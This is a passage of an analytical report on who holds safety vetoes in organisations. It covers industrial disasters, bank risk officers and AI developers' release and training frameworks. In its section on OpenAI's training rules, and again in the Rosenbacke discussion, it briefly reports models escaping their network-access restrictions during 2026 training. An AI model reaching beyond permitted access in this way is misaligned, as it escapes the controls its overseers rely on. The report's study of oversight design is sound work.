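| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Line managers who also answered for cost and schedule | Yes, with little power over operations |
| GM ignition switch, 2004–2014 | Nobody | None with responsibility from design to recall |
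| 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | Programme leaders who also answered for cost and schedule | None across the company |
| Door plug, 2024 | Nobody, for the job of refitting the bolts | Yes, since 2021 |

The ignition switch is the clearest failure caused by having no owner, and the door plug failure had the same cause on a smaller scale, on a factory floor. Deepwater Horizon and the 737 MAX had owners whose other goals conflicted with safety. Texas City belongs partly in each group, because the manager had strong reasons to cut costs and BP had not made clear who was responsible for the risk of explosions.

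These causes need different remedies. Naming an owner would probably have shortened the ignition-switch case, because somebody would have had to explain why it was still open. It would have helped much less with the MAX, which already had named leaders. Independent engineers who controlled the technical standards would have had a better chance of catching the problem there, if they had known about the test pilot's ten-second reaction time.

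BP and Boeing had each created a central safety post before the Deepwater Horizon and door plug accidents. BP's safety chief had no real control over drilling, and Boeing's safety office was still trying to explain its system to the workforce. The two cases show that appointing a safety chief is not enough to prevent accidents, but they are a poor test of an office that has both a veto and its own engineers.

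These cases are famous because something went badly wrong, which makes them a misleading sample. If 80 decentralised and 20 centralised oil companies each had a 5% chance of a disaster, then on average four decentralised companies and one centralised company would have one. A researcher who studied only those five would find that 80% were decentralised and might blame decentralisation, although structure made no difference. The University of Bristol's *Minimising the Risks of Major Industrial Accidents* describes research that found similar organisational precursors in the Columbia accident, the Texas City explosion and the collapse of a ferry walkway. Those precursors may be real causes, but to find out, researchers have to check how common they are in companies that had no disaster, since almost every company has deadlines and budget cuts.

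Studying only disasters can also make central safety offices look less effective than they are, because an explosion that an office prevented never becomes a case study. Comparing a company's safety record before and after it creates an office has the opposite bias, because companies usually create one after an exceptionally bad year, and the next few years would probably have been better anyway.

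An evaluation carried out two years after a disaster may also find the safety office at its strongest. Journé, Laroche and colleagues, in *Human and Organisational Factors*, describe how companies take the human and organisational side of safety seriously mainly after accidents, while the staff who work on it often have marginal positions in normal times. BP roughly fits this pattern. Its safety function reported to the chief executive in 2010 but shared a group with venture investments in 2020. A fairer test would follow many companies for a decade or more, including ones that never made the news, and measure how much power their safety staff had.

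## Banks: what measurements of risk officers show

Researchers can use banks to compare organisations without selecting them because they had a disaster. Hundreds of banks do much the same business, publish regular accounts and tell shareholders who their senior managers are. The same crisis hit nearly all of them in 2007 and 2008, so researchers can check whether banks with powerful risk officers came through it better.

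### Three lines and a chief risk officer

Most large banks divide risk control into three lines. The first line is the business units, which make the loans and trades. They own the risks they take, so they must stay within agreed limits and answer for losses. The second line is a risk function that measures exposures, proposes limits and challenges the business units. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two and reports to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors popularised the scheme in 2013 as the "three lines of defence" and shortened the name to "three lines" in 2020.

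The scheme resembles a named owner with a separate safety office, but unlike Britain's regime of personal liability, it assigns duties to departments rather than people. It also does not specify whether the second line can refuse anything. At some banks, a large loan needs the risk function's approval, but thousands of small loans totalling the same amount do not.

The chief risk officer runs the second line. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules made under it required American banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have one. The officer reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* lists the main duties as setting policies for risk oversight, checking that managers keep to their limits, and managing exposures and controls. Under a circular from the Swiss regulator,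 FINMA (2017), the board appoints and removes the chief risk officer, which gives the officer some protection from a chief executive who dislikes the advice.

### Who did better in 2008

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength of the risk function at 72 large American banks. Four of its six parts measure whether the bank has a chief risk officer, whether that person is an executive officer, whether they are among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two measure whether any independent member of the board's risk committee has worked in finance, and whether the committee meets more often than average.

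Ellul and Yerramilli's main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 13 days). The typical figure was 4.7%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had about 11% lower tail risk during it, along with fewer bad loans and higher profits. They then followed the banks from 1995 to 2010 and compared each one with itself in other years. A rise of one standard deviation in the index went with 13% lower tail risk the following year, which would reduce the typical fall from 4.7% to 4.1%.

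The result is weaker evidence about risk officers than it seems, because the index combines them with board committees. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the two, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with better committees, while higher relative pay for the risk officer was associated mainly with higher profits. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither part alone had a clear link to tail risk. Banks with strong risk functions had also bought fewer of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the difference largely disappeared after a fuller adjustment for bank size.

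Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, found that among 372 American banks, having a chief risk officer on the executive board made no clear difference to share returns between July 2007 and December 2008. For 85 mostly larger banks, they could also study whom the risk officer reported to. After adjusting for size, capital and other characteristics, returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose risk officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive.

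Those differences are very large, given that the average bank in this group lost 26%. But only seven of the 85 risk officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive. In a group of seven, one bank that does 70 percentage points better than expected raises the average by 10 points. Aebi and colleagues got similar results with other measures of performance, but from the same 13 banks. Their finding is also of little use in judging the American rule, under which a risk officer reports to both the board and the chief executive.

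A risk officer's pay is another sign of their standing. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, studied subprime lenders, which lent to people with poor credit. According to Ellul and Yerramilli's summary of one result, fewer borrowers defaulted at lenders where the risk manager received a larger share of the top five executives' pay. Defaults reflect the quality of decisions more directly than share prices do. But a lender that pays its risk manager well probably takes care in other ways too, which could also explain the lower defaults.

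### Cautious banks and strong risk officers

The same doubt applies to all three studies. A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and hire a strong risk officer, so the officer may not be the reason it takes fewer risks.

Suppose 50 cautious banks each have a 10% chance of a heavy loss, and 50 bold banks each have a 30% chance. Forty of the cautious banks and ten of the bold ones have strong risk offices, but these offices have no effect on losses. On average, seven of the 50 banks with a strong office will suffer a heavy loss, compared with 13 of the 50 without one, so the offices will appear to cut the risk almost in half.

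Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence of this in their own data. Banks that suffered badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions than other banks over the following decade, and did not strengthen them any faster. A bank's appetite for risk seems to be fairly stable, and even a crisis may not change it.

Comparing each bank with itself over time controls for traits that stay the same, but not for changes in how much risk the bank wants to take. A new chief executive who wants less risk might promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest assets in the same year, and the fall in risk would then be wrongly attributed to the officer.

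To address this problem, Ellul and Yerramilli looked for something that would strengthen a bank's risk function without affecting its risk in any other way. They used the improvement that other banks of similar size had made between 1998 and 2000. The link between strong risk functions and lower risk remained. But banks of similar size face the same laws and often follow the same fashions, so their improvements could reflect changes in the business. Ellul and Yerramilli accept that the two explanations are very hard to tell apart, and claim only that changing appetites for risk cannot explain the whole result.

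### When a law requires the appointment

The Dodd-Frank Act allowed a better test because it required some banks to add risk officers or committees they had not chosen to have. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared those banks with others that were subject to the same rules but already complied. If risk officers and committees reduce risk, risk should have fallen further at the banks that had to add them.

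After the law, share prices swung less both at the 14 banks that had to set up a risk committee and at the 38 that already had one, but the drop was no larger at the 14. Banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer seemed to become riskier than the comparison group, by nearly a quarter of the typical level.

That last result deserves little weight, because only four banks had to appoint a risk officer, against 19 that already had one. Risk had also jumped more during the crisis at the banks that already complied, so it had further to fall afterwards. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the apparent increase was no longer statistically significant.

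The final version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), also reports no evidence of an effect. The team ran 120 versions of the analysis on data up to 2018. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), 3% showed significantly lower risk, 14% significantly higher risk and 83% no significant difference. The evidence is better for committees than for risk officers, because too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold to study risk officers separately.

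This conflicts with Ellul and Yerramilli less than it appears to, because they measured how strong a risk function was, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether the post or committee existed. A bank can comply with the law by hiring a risk officer whose advice is ignored. The banks that had gone without a risk officer may also have been the ones that needed one least.

Some researchers think that risk officers made matters worse. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, noticed that many banks appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century and that their holdings of new, complex derivatives then rose sharply. Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017) gives the study's sample as the 157 largest American banks. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin suggest that risk officers wanted to earn the most profit for a given level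 of risk and saw derivatives as a way to do it. They also suggest that other managers may have become less careful once somebody else was in charge of risk. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that risk officers had "rebranded themselves" and tried to shrink banks' safety margins.

The second reason is the same worry as with checkers who relax when they have a partner. But the selection problem could also produce this result, because a bank that plans to trade more derivatives has good reason to hire a risk officer first. Banks also use derivatives to protect themselves, so holding more of them doesn't necessarily mean losing more money.

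### A veto over mortgages

The most convincing study, *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014), examined about 76,000 mortgage applications made to one large European bank between 2008 and 2011, so it does not rely on comparisons between banks. The bank's system gave each applicant a rating from 1 (best) to 12 and compared the loan with the value of the home. Loan officers could approve the safer applications themselves, but the riskier ones also needed a risk manager's approval.

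The bank rewarded loan officers for lending more, paid risk managers a fixed salary, and blamed the risk managers if too many borrowers defaulted. Risk managers never met the applicants and worked only from the documents and from emails and calls with the loan officer. In one example, a risk manager refused a loan to a couple who wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed work, because nobody had included the cost of repairs and the couple's income would not have covered it.

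Applications just on either side of the threshold were nearly alike, except that only one group went to a risk manager. From May 2009, the threshold for loans worth 90–100% of the home's value lay between ratings 5 and 6. Among borrowers with rating 5, whom no risk manager had reviewed, 4.36% defaulted within two years. Among those with rating 6, which indicated higher risk but required a risk manager's review, only 2.54% defaulted. With fuller adjustments, Berg estimated that involving risk managers cut defaults by more than half.

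Two further checks support this result. Loan officers could alter the figures they entered to avoid a review, so Berg repeated the analysis using the first figures they had typed in. The bank had also moved the threshold in May 2009, and defaults dropped at about that time among the types of loan newly subject to review, with no similar drop among the rest. A cautious culture cannot explain this difference, because both groups of loans came from the same bank.

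Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw. As a rough illustration of how their veto worked, suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 40 would default, and the risk managers refuse 200. To halve the default rate from 4% to 2%, they can approve only 16 defaulters among the other 800. The 200 refusals must therefore include 24 people who would have defaulted and 176 who would have kept up their payments, or about seven good borrowers for every bad one.

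Refusals may not explain the whole effect, because it would be hard to catch 60% of future defaulters by refusing a fifth of the applications. Berg compares risk managers to the devil's advocate who argued against candidates for sainthood. The advocate rarely defeated a candidate, but people put forward better cases because they knew one would be there. Loan officers who expected a review may likewise have prepared applications more carefully or dropped weak ones. DeYoung (2014), in *Session on "Risk Management"*, called the results large and robust but wanted to know more about what explained them.

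Berg's findings fit the model in which two advocates with opposite rewards investigate better than one neutral person. But they come from a single bank where the risk function could veto individual decisions, and many chief risk officers have no such veto over a trading desk.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

One bad mortgage costs a bank relatively little, but in March 2021 a single client, Archegos Capital Management, cost Credit Suisse about $5.5 billion. The bank had earned less than $20 million from Archegos in 2020. Archegos invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, in the shares of a few companies through swaps, under which Credit Suisse paid Archegos any gain on the shares and collected any loss. When the shares fell, Archegos could not pay, and the deposit it had put up as security, called margin, covered only a small part of what it owed.

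The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the bank's board, which published the report that July. In 2019 the business had agreed to reduce the margin on Archegos's swaps to about 7.5%. During 2020 the bank's estimate of its potential exposure to Archegos rose above ten times the limit. The business's own risk managers saw the breaches, as did credit officers in the second line, some of whom pressed for action. A committee with members from both the business and the second line discussed Archegos in September 2020 and then not again until 8 March 2021.

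By then the business had drafted terms that would have required more than $1 billion in extra margin. Archegos kept cancelling calls to discuss them. The bank had the right to raise the margin at a few days' notice but carried on negotiating, and in the two weeks before the collapse it paid Archegos $2.4 billion, mostly gains due under the swaps.

The bank had limits, committees and warning systems. The investigators found that the systems had worked, but people had failed to act on what they showed. Each line could also be reassured by the other's involvement, as the organisations behind the Nimrod safety case were. Nobody took the necessary step of setting a date after which Archegos could make no new trades without paying.

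Credit Suisse's chief risk officer sat on its executive board, which raises a bank's score on an index like Ellul and Yerramilli's. According to the report, though, the most senior executives did not learn of the danger from Archegos until the week it collapsed.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology companies and held their deposits. It had put much of those deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

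The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, from April until nearly the end of the year. But it had bought most of the bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it did have one, so the vacancy does not explain those purchases. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, found in its April 2023 review that the bank had breached its own interest-rate risk limits on and off since 2017.

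The vacancy probably did more harm to the bank's chances of correcting the mistake. In April 2022, managers changed an assumption about how long depositors would keep their money at the bank. According to the review, they had little support for the change, which lowered the measured risk without reducing the actual risk. A strong risk officer would have been the obvious person to object. The bank also sold protection it had bought against rising interest rates, and it paid senior managers partly for short-term profits, with no adjustment for risk.

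In May 2022 supervisors also criticised the board's oversight, the risk management programme and internal audit, but they did not force the bank to fix the problems quickly. The Federal Reserve's review blames the Fed's own supervisors for that.

The risk committee of Silicon Valley Bank's board met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before. Ellul and Yerramilli's index would count that as a sign of strength, but a committee may meet often because the bank is in trouble. The index covers posts, pay and meetings, so it also doesn't measure what risk staff do with their time. Mikes, a researcher at Harvard Business School, found that some risk functions concentrate on measurement, while others distrust the numbers and give senior managers scenarios and expert opinions. At Silicon Valley Bank, managers changed a model that had shown the danger.

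### Financial losses and physical harm

A bank earns more interest from riskier borrowers, so it plans for some defaults. A risk officer therefore tries to find the right amount of risk, which can mean recommending more. This makes the Dodd-Frank results hard to interpret, because a bank that trusts its controls might sensibly take more risk. At the battery company, customers may gain from an early release, but more garage fires don't earn anyone a higher return.

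Lost money is also easier to replace than lost lives. Banks hold capital to absorb losses, and Credit Suisse survived its Archegos losses for two years before UBS took it over. The American government guaranteed all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits two days after it failed. Neither capital nor a guarantee can bring back people who die in a fire, so a safety office has reason to accept more false stops than a mortgage department would.

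The measurements suit ordinary losses better than catastrophes. The tail-risk measure covers about 13 bad days a year, and most banks survive all of them. Even this literature has little evidence about real disasters, because the 72 banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's index went through the same crisis.

The pressures on people are more alike. The loan officer who earns more by lending more is in much the same position as the head of bikes, and the salaried risk manager resembles the head of safety. Berg's result is therefore a reasonable guide for decisions that a company makes often and can check within a year or two, such as approving minor product changes, but a weaker guide for a one-off judgement like the one about the charging software.

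## AI companies: who can stop a model on paper

Releasing a new AI model is more like the charging-software decision than like approving a mortgage. Each model can do things its predecessors couldn't, developers are still inventing the tests, and a rival may release its own model within weeks. The leading developers have published frameworks that explain how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but they wrote these rules themselves and can change them.

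### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

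Before OpenAI releases a model, staff test it and report what it can do. If the model crosses a threshold, a second report describes the safeguards and the remaining risk. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes, which it should try to keep as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides.

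The advisory group cannot veto a release. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, which the framework says cannot "filibuster". The group can only recommend changes to the framework, so the executives whom the framework is supposed to restrain normally decide its final text.

Above them is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand reports and reverse decisions. In 2024 OpenAI announced that this would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Delaware's attorney general reviewed OpenAI's corporate restructuring in October 2025 and confirmed in the terms of that review that the committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.

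The committee therefore has the formal authority that the advisory group lacks. In practice, that authority depends on what the committee's members hear, and the framework does not require leadership to tell them each time it rejects the group's advice. Adding that requirement would take little effort. Employees can already request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so leadership would find it hard to hide a rejection from everyone.

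These rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that most of the document dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the document before any model reached that threshold.

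OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before staff can use it for practical work, and another before outsiders can use it. It says the company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every release the framework covers, so OpenAI should clarify whether the newer wording adds reviews or makes the existing ones optional.

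### Several vetoes over a training run

OpenAI published different rules on 29 September 2026 for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for succeeding at tasks. Earlier that year, models in training and testing had escaped the restrictions on their network access.

The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports OpenAI's proposal that each training run should have a safety case. Several senior managers should review it, each able to veto the run. The research leaders in charge of the run answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect both. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists the reviewers as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would ideally add the board and some technical staff, so that one level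 of management does not hold all the vetoes.

This combines a named owner with separate vetoes. Putting the safety case in a performance review is also better than paying a bonus for a year without incidents, because a manager can judge the safety case before anything goes wrong. But it matters who that manager is. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* (aidatumpoint) reports that a 2026 reorganisation placed OpenAI's safety teams under a vice-president for research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer. If so, the head of safety may have to veto a run that their own superiors want.

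The reviewers all read the same safety case, so their vetoes will overlap. Each could also assume that another reviewer has read it closely, as happened with the RAF's Nimrod aircraft.

Under another of the guidelines, the affected run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. This deals well with the volunteer's dilemma, because the run stops if everyone waits for somebody else to respond.

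The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use or release of the finished model. OpenAI has started applying them but expects to revise them. For now, its written rules are stricter about training a model than about releasing it. One head of safety can block a training run, but only the board can stop the chief executive from releasing a model. The training vetoes will be much weaker if the chief executive can override them.

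### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The main decision-makers are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are above them. The Trust's trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of the board.

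Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied until February 2026, staff wrote a report on what the model could do, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to release it. They had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust before going ahead. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its governance commitments as similar to the previous ones, but thezvi says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it creates veto points with the chief science officer, chief executive, board and Trust for big advances in capability.

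On that reading, more people can say no at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and some of them are outside management. The officer is a less independent check. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. As a co-founder, he has the standing to stop a release but also a strong interest in the company's success, so his position is more like the head of bikes' than the head of safety's.

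The Trust has gained some influence over information about model risks. Anthropic now publishes risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them. According to Anthropic (2026), since April the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewers. The company must also brief the Trust regularly. Better information should make any veto the Trust holds more useful.

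Meanwhile, Anthropic's policy has become less definite about when anyone should use a veto. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the policy used to commit the company to stop training a model that crossed certain thresholds unless it could be certain the model was safe. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this with more flexible responses, and the policy now describes its safety roadmap as public goals on which the company will grade itself, rather than hard commitments. A later revision clarifies that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks it should. thezvi concludes that the policy now rests mainly on trust. Outsiders can question the reasoning in the risk reports, but an executive who wants to stop a release can no longer point to a rule that requires it.

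### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other four companies' frameworks, as published in 2025, are less specific about who decides. Google DeepMind gives the decision to internal councils, which must find the safety case adequate before the company releases a model that has crossed a threshold. Microsoft gives it to the executives responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates. Meta refers to a leadership team. xAI, the developer of Grok, said it intended to appoint an owner for each major risk. This is the closest of the four to the single-owner arrangement, but only once the company has appointed the owners.

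| Framework | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can veto or reverse | Who else is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, releases | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board's safety committee | Staff who request a summary |
| OpenAI, training runs | Research leaders, through a safety case | Several senior leaders | Each of those leaders | Other staff |
| Anthropic | Staff who assess the model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either of them and, according to thezvi, the board and Trust for big advances | The public, through risk reports |
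| Google DeepMind | Teams that write the safety case | Internal councils | The same councils | Governments, if a serious risk remains |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executives for AI governance, or delegates | The board, through ordinary oversight | Internal auditors |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | The same team | Not specified |
| xAI | Risk owners, once appointed | Not specified | Not specified | Law enforcement, for imminent threats |

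### Why executives keep the final say

OpenAI's framework does not explain why leadership makes the final decision. The remark about filibustering suggests that OpenAI worried the advisory group could block a release by taking too long. The framework also has a fast track for urgent dangers, and a single executive can usually act faster than a committee.

Anthropic is more explicit about why it won't bind itself in advance. In its policy, it describes a collective action problem, in which each company acts in its own interest and everyone ends up worse off. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if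 competitors were "blazing ahead".

OpenAI similarly allows itself to relax its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

The argument about competitors may be right about when to pause, but it does not show that the chief executive should decide. A safety officer could also take rivals into account, and would have less to gain from concluding that a pause was pointless. The companies' better argument is that even a good reviewer makes some mistaken vetoes, and somebody has to be able to overrule them. That could be a board committee with no sales target to meet, though directors would need enough time and technical help to judge the evidence.

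Anthropic accepts that executives can be a source of risk. For AI that could automate most AI research, it recommends that every developer restrict the ability of insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around the rules on using its models. The recommendation concerns misuse inside the company, but the same reasoning could apply to decisions about releasing models.

### What the law asks

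The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

One commitment in the code divides responsibility for risk much like the three lines used by banks. Executives own the risks, and they can be the people who run research or products. At least one other executive, who must not run research or products, supports and monitors how they manage those risks. A board committee or an independent body oversees the work, and somebody such as the head of internal audit checks whether the arrangement is adequate. The company must give these people enough staff, money and information, but the code does not require it to give the monitoring executive a veto.

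California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing risk, describe the internal governance that ensures they carry it out, and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The act also protects employees who report serious dangers. It does not require a company to name the person who makes safety decisions or to give anyone a veto.

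The act makes a company's voluntary promises enforceable in court, because the company can be penalised for breaking its own framework. But it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to limit what it promises. According to its policy, Anthropic handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. OpenAI also has separate documents for the law and its own approach.

OpenAI's legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the Californian act and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for the EU code. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. The document refers readers to the 2025 framework for more detail on release decisions. It lists by job title who may propose changes to its text, including the head of safety systems and the general counsel.

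A regulator given only the name of a legal entity knows whom to fine, but not whom to ask why a model was released. Bovens called this treating the company as a single actor. OpenAI's public document is only a summary of the version it prepares for the EU code, and the full version may be more specific. If the report about its reorganisation is right, OpenAI could not use the vice-president for research and safety as its monitoring executive, because that person also runs research.

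### Outside grades

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, December 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. One criterion is whether the company has named an owner for every risk it tracks. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework combining the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%, so companies could improve considerably by copying one another.

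These scores cover only written policies. A company could raise its score by naming a risk owner in its policy, even if that person had no budget or influence. A low score is probably more informative than a high one, because a company that has not written down who owns a risk may not have decided.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, uses a panel of experts to grade AI companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D−. In the 2026 edition, the institute asks OpenAI to end its leadership's power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group.

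That change would give OpenAI a central safety office with a firm veto over releases, at least on paper. But leadership would still choose the group's members every year and could replace anyone who used the veto too often. Mistaken vetoes would also stand unless someone else could review them. Giving members longer terms and letting only the board committee overrule the group would deal with both problems.

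### "Who Can Say No?"

In *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask every developer to go beyond describing its process and publicly answer three questions: who inside the company can stop a model and who is accountable for letting it go ahead, who outside can check the decision, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it.

A satisfactory account of who can stop a model names a person, not just a committee or job title. It gives the date the arrangement took effect and a number that someone else could measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It also shows that someone has used the power to stop a model, or tested it with independent observers present. A company that has done neither should say so.

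Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures to support this:

- A record of each important decision, made before anyone acts on it, showing who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the company could still reverse course. The public would see a summary with the decision-maker's name, including the name of anyone who overrode a warning. Objectors' names would stay with a supervisor, to protect junior staff.
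- A supervisor inside each company, paid from a fund shared by all the developers, who could halt certain actions, such as starting a very large training run.
- Two published times for each new model, one for building it and one for checking it, and a rule about which checks must finish before the next step.

The third measure responds to an incident at OpenAI in 2026. Engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. A veto would have done little good in those two months, because its holders did not yet know what the traffic meant.

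OpenAI's current rules meet parts of the four-part test. They have dates, and the chief executive is a known person. The training guidelines assign vetoes to posts, which can fall vacant, as the chief risk officer's did at Silicon Valley Bank. There is also a number. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI's research jobs stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This measures how quickly the machines respond. Whether anyone would give the order is a harder question, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control from institutional control.

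In 2026 OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. This is good evidence that the company's leaders can stop training when they want to, but not that the head of safety could stop it when they don't, which is what a veto is for. The demand for a tested stop would be more useful if it required a case where somebody had said no to a person with more power.

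A company could also stage a test, though OpenAI has moved away from this. The 2023 version of its framework called for safety drills at least once a year, but the 2025 version prioritised continuous attempts to break its safeguards over drills. Those attempts show whether the safeguards hold, while a drill can show whether people know who may stop a run and how. A drill is still a weak test of whether people would be willing to stop a launch, because no real launch is at stake. Planting a flawed safety case among the ordinary reviews would be a harder test.

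The evidence for the wider proposal is limited. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined 50 older arrangements, including football referees and missile inspections, and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. But they chose arrangements that people still remember, so they may have missed single rules that came to nothing. They also accept that the theories they draw on do not show that their measures would work.

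Under the proposal, one company could start alone by publishing its answers, with little competitive disadvantage because they would reveal nothing about how its models work. This may be too optimistic, because a published record of overruled warnings would help anyone suing the company. Some General Motors employees avoided taking notes because of a similar worry. A law requiring every developer to keep the same record would remove the disadvantage of going first, but legislation is the proposal's last step.

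## AI and software companies: what happened when safety and products conflicted

A written safety rule is most seriously tested when following it would delay a product or make it less popular. Social networks faced such conflicts before AI developers did, and the best-documented case is Facebook, because employees gave so many internal documents to journalists.

### Facebook's civic integrity team

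Facebook used the word "integrity" for its work against misinformation, hate speech and other harmful uses of the network. Samidh Chakrabarti led the civic integrity team, which concentrated on elections and politics. TIME reported in 2021 that the team's members took an informal oath to put the public's interest before Facebook's. They could study harms and propose changes, but the public policy department, which handled relations with governments, and the staff responsible for growth could each block a change to what users saw.

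The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that integrity staff at Facebook had proposed limiting the reach of posts favoured by a small group of extremely active users, who tended to spread more partisan and misleading material. Joel Kaplan, a senior policy executive, objected, and the dispute went to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Zuckerberg approved the change but cut its strength by 80%, and indicated that he did not want more proposals like it.

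Another dispute concerned how Facebook ranked posts. In 2018 it began favouring posts that drew comments and reshares, and its own researchers found that this rewarded anger. They suggested that Facebook stop boosting posts that its software predicted people would reshare widely. Facebook did this for political and health posts in spring 2020. According to an internal memo published by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it noticeably reduced the company's measure of user interaction.

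In both disputes, one person with authority over the whole company heard the arguments and decided, which is how overruling is supposed to work. But he judged the safety proposals largely by their effect on the product's measure of success, so only proposals that barely lowered it could pass. A different reporting line for the team would not have changed that. His leadership explains these decisions better than the company's structure does, although the structure gave the policy department a say over proposals that might annoy politicians.

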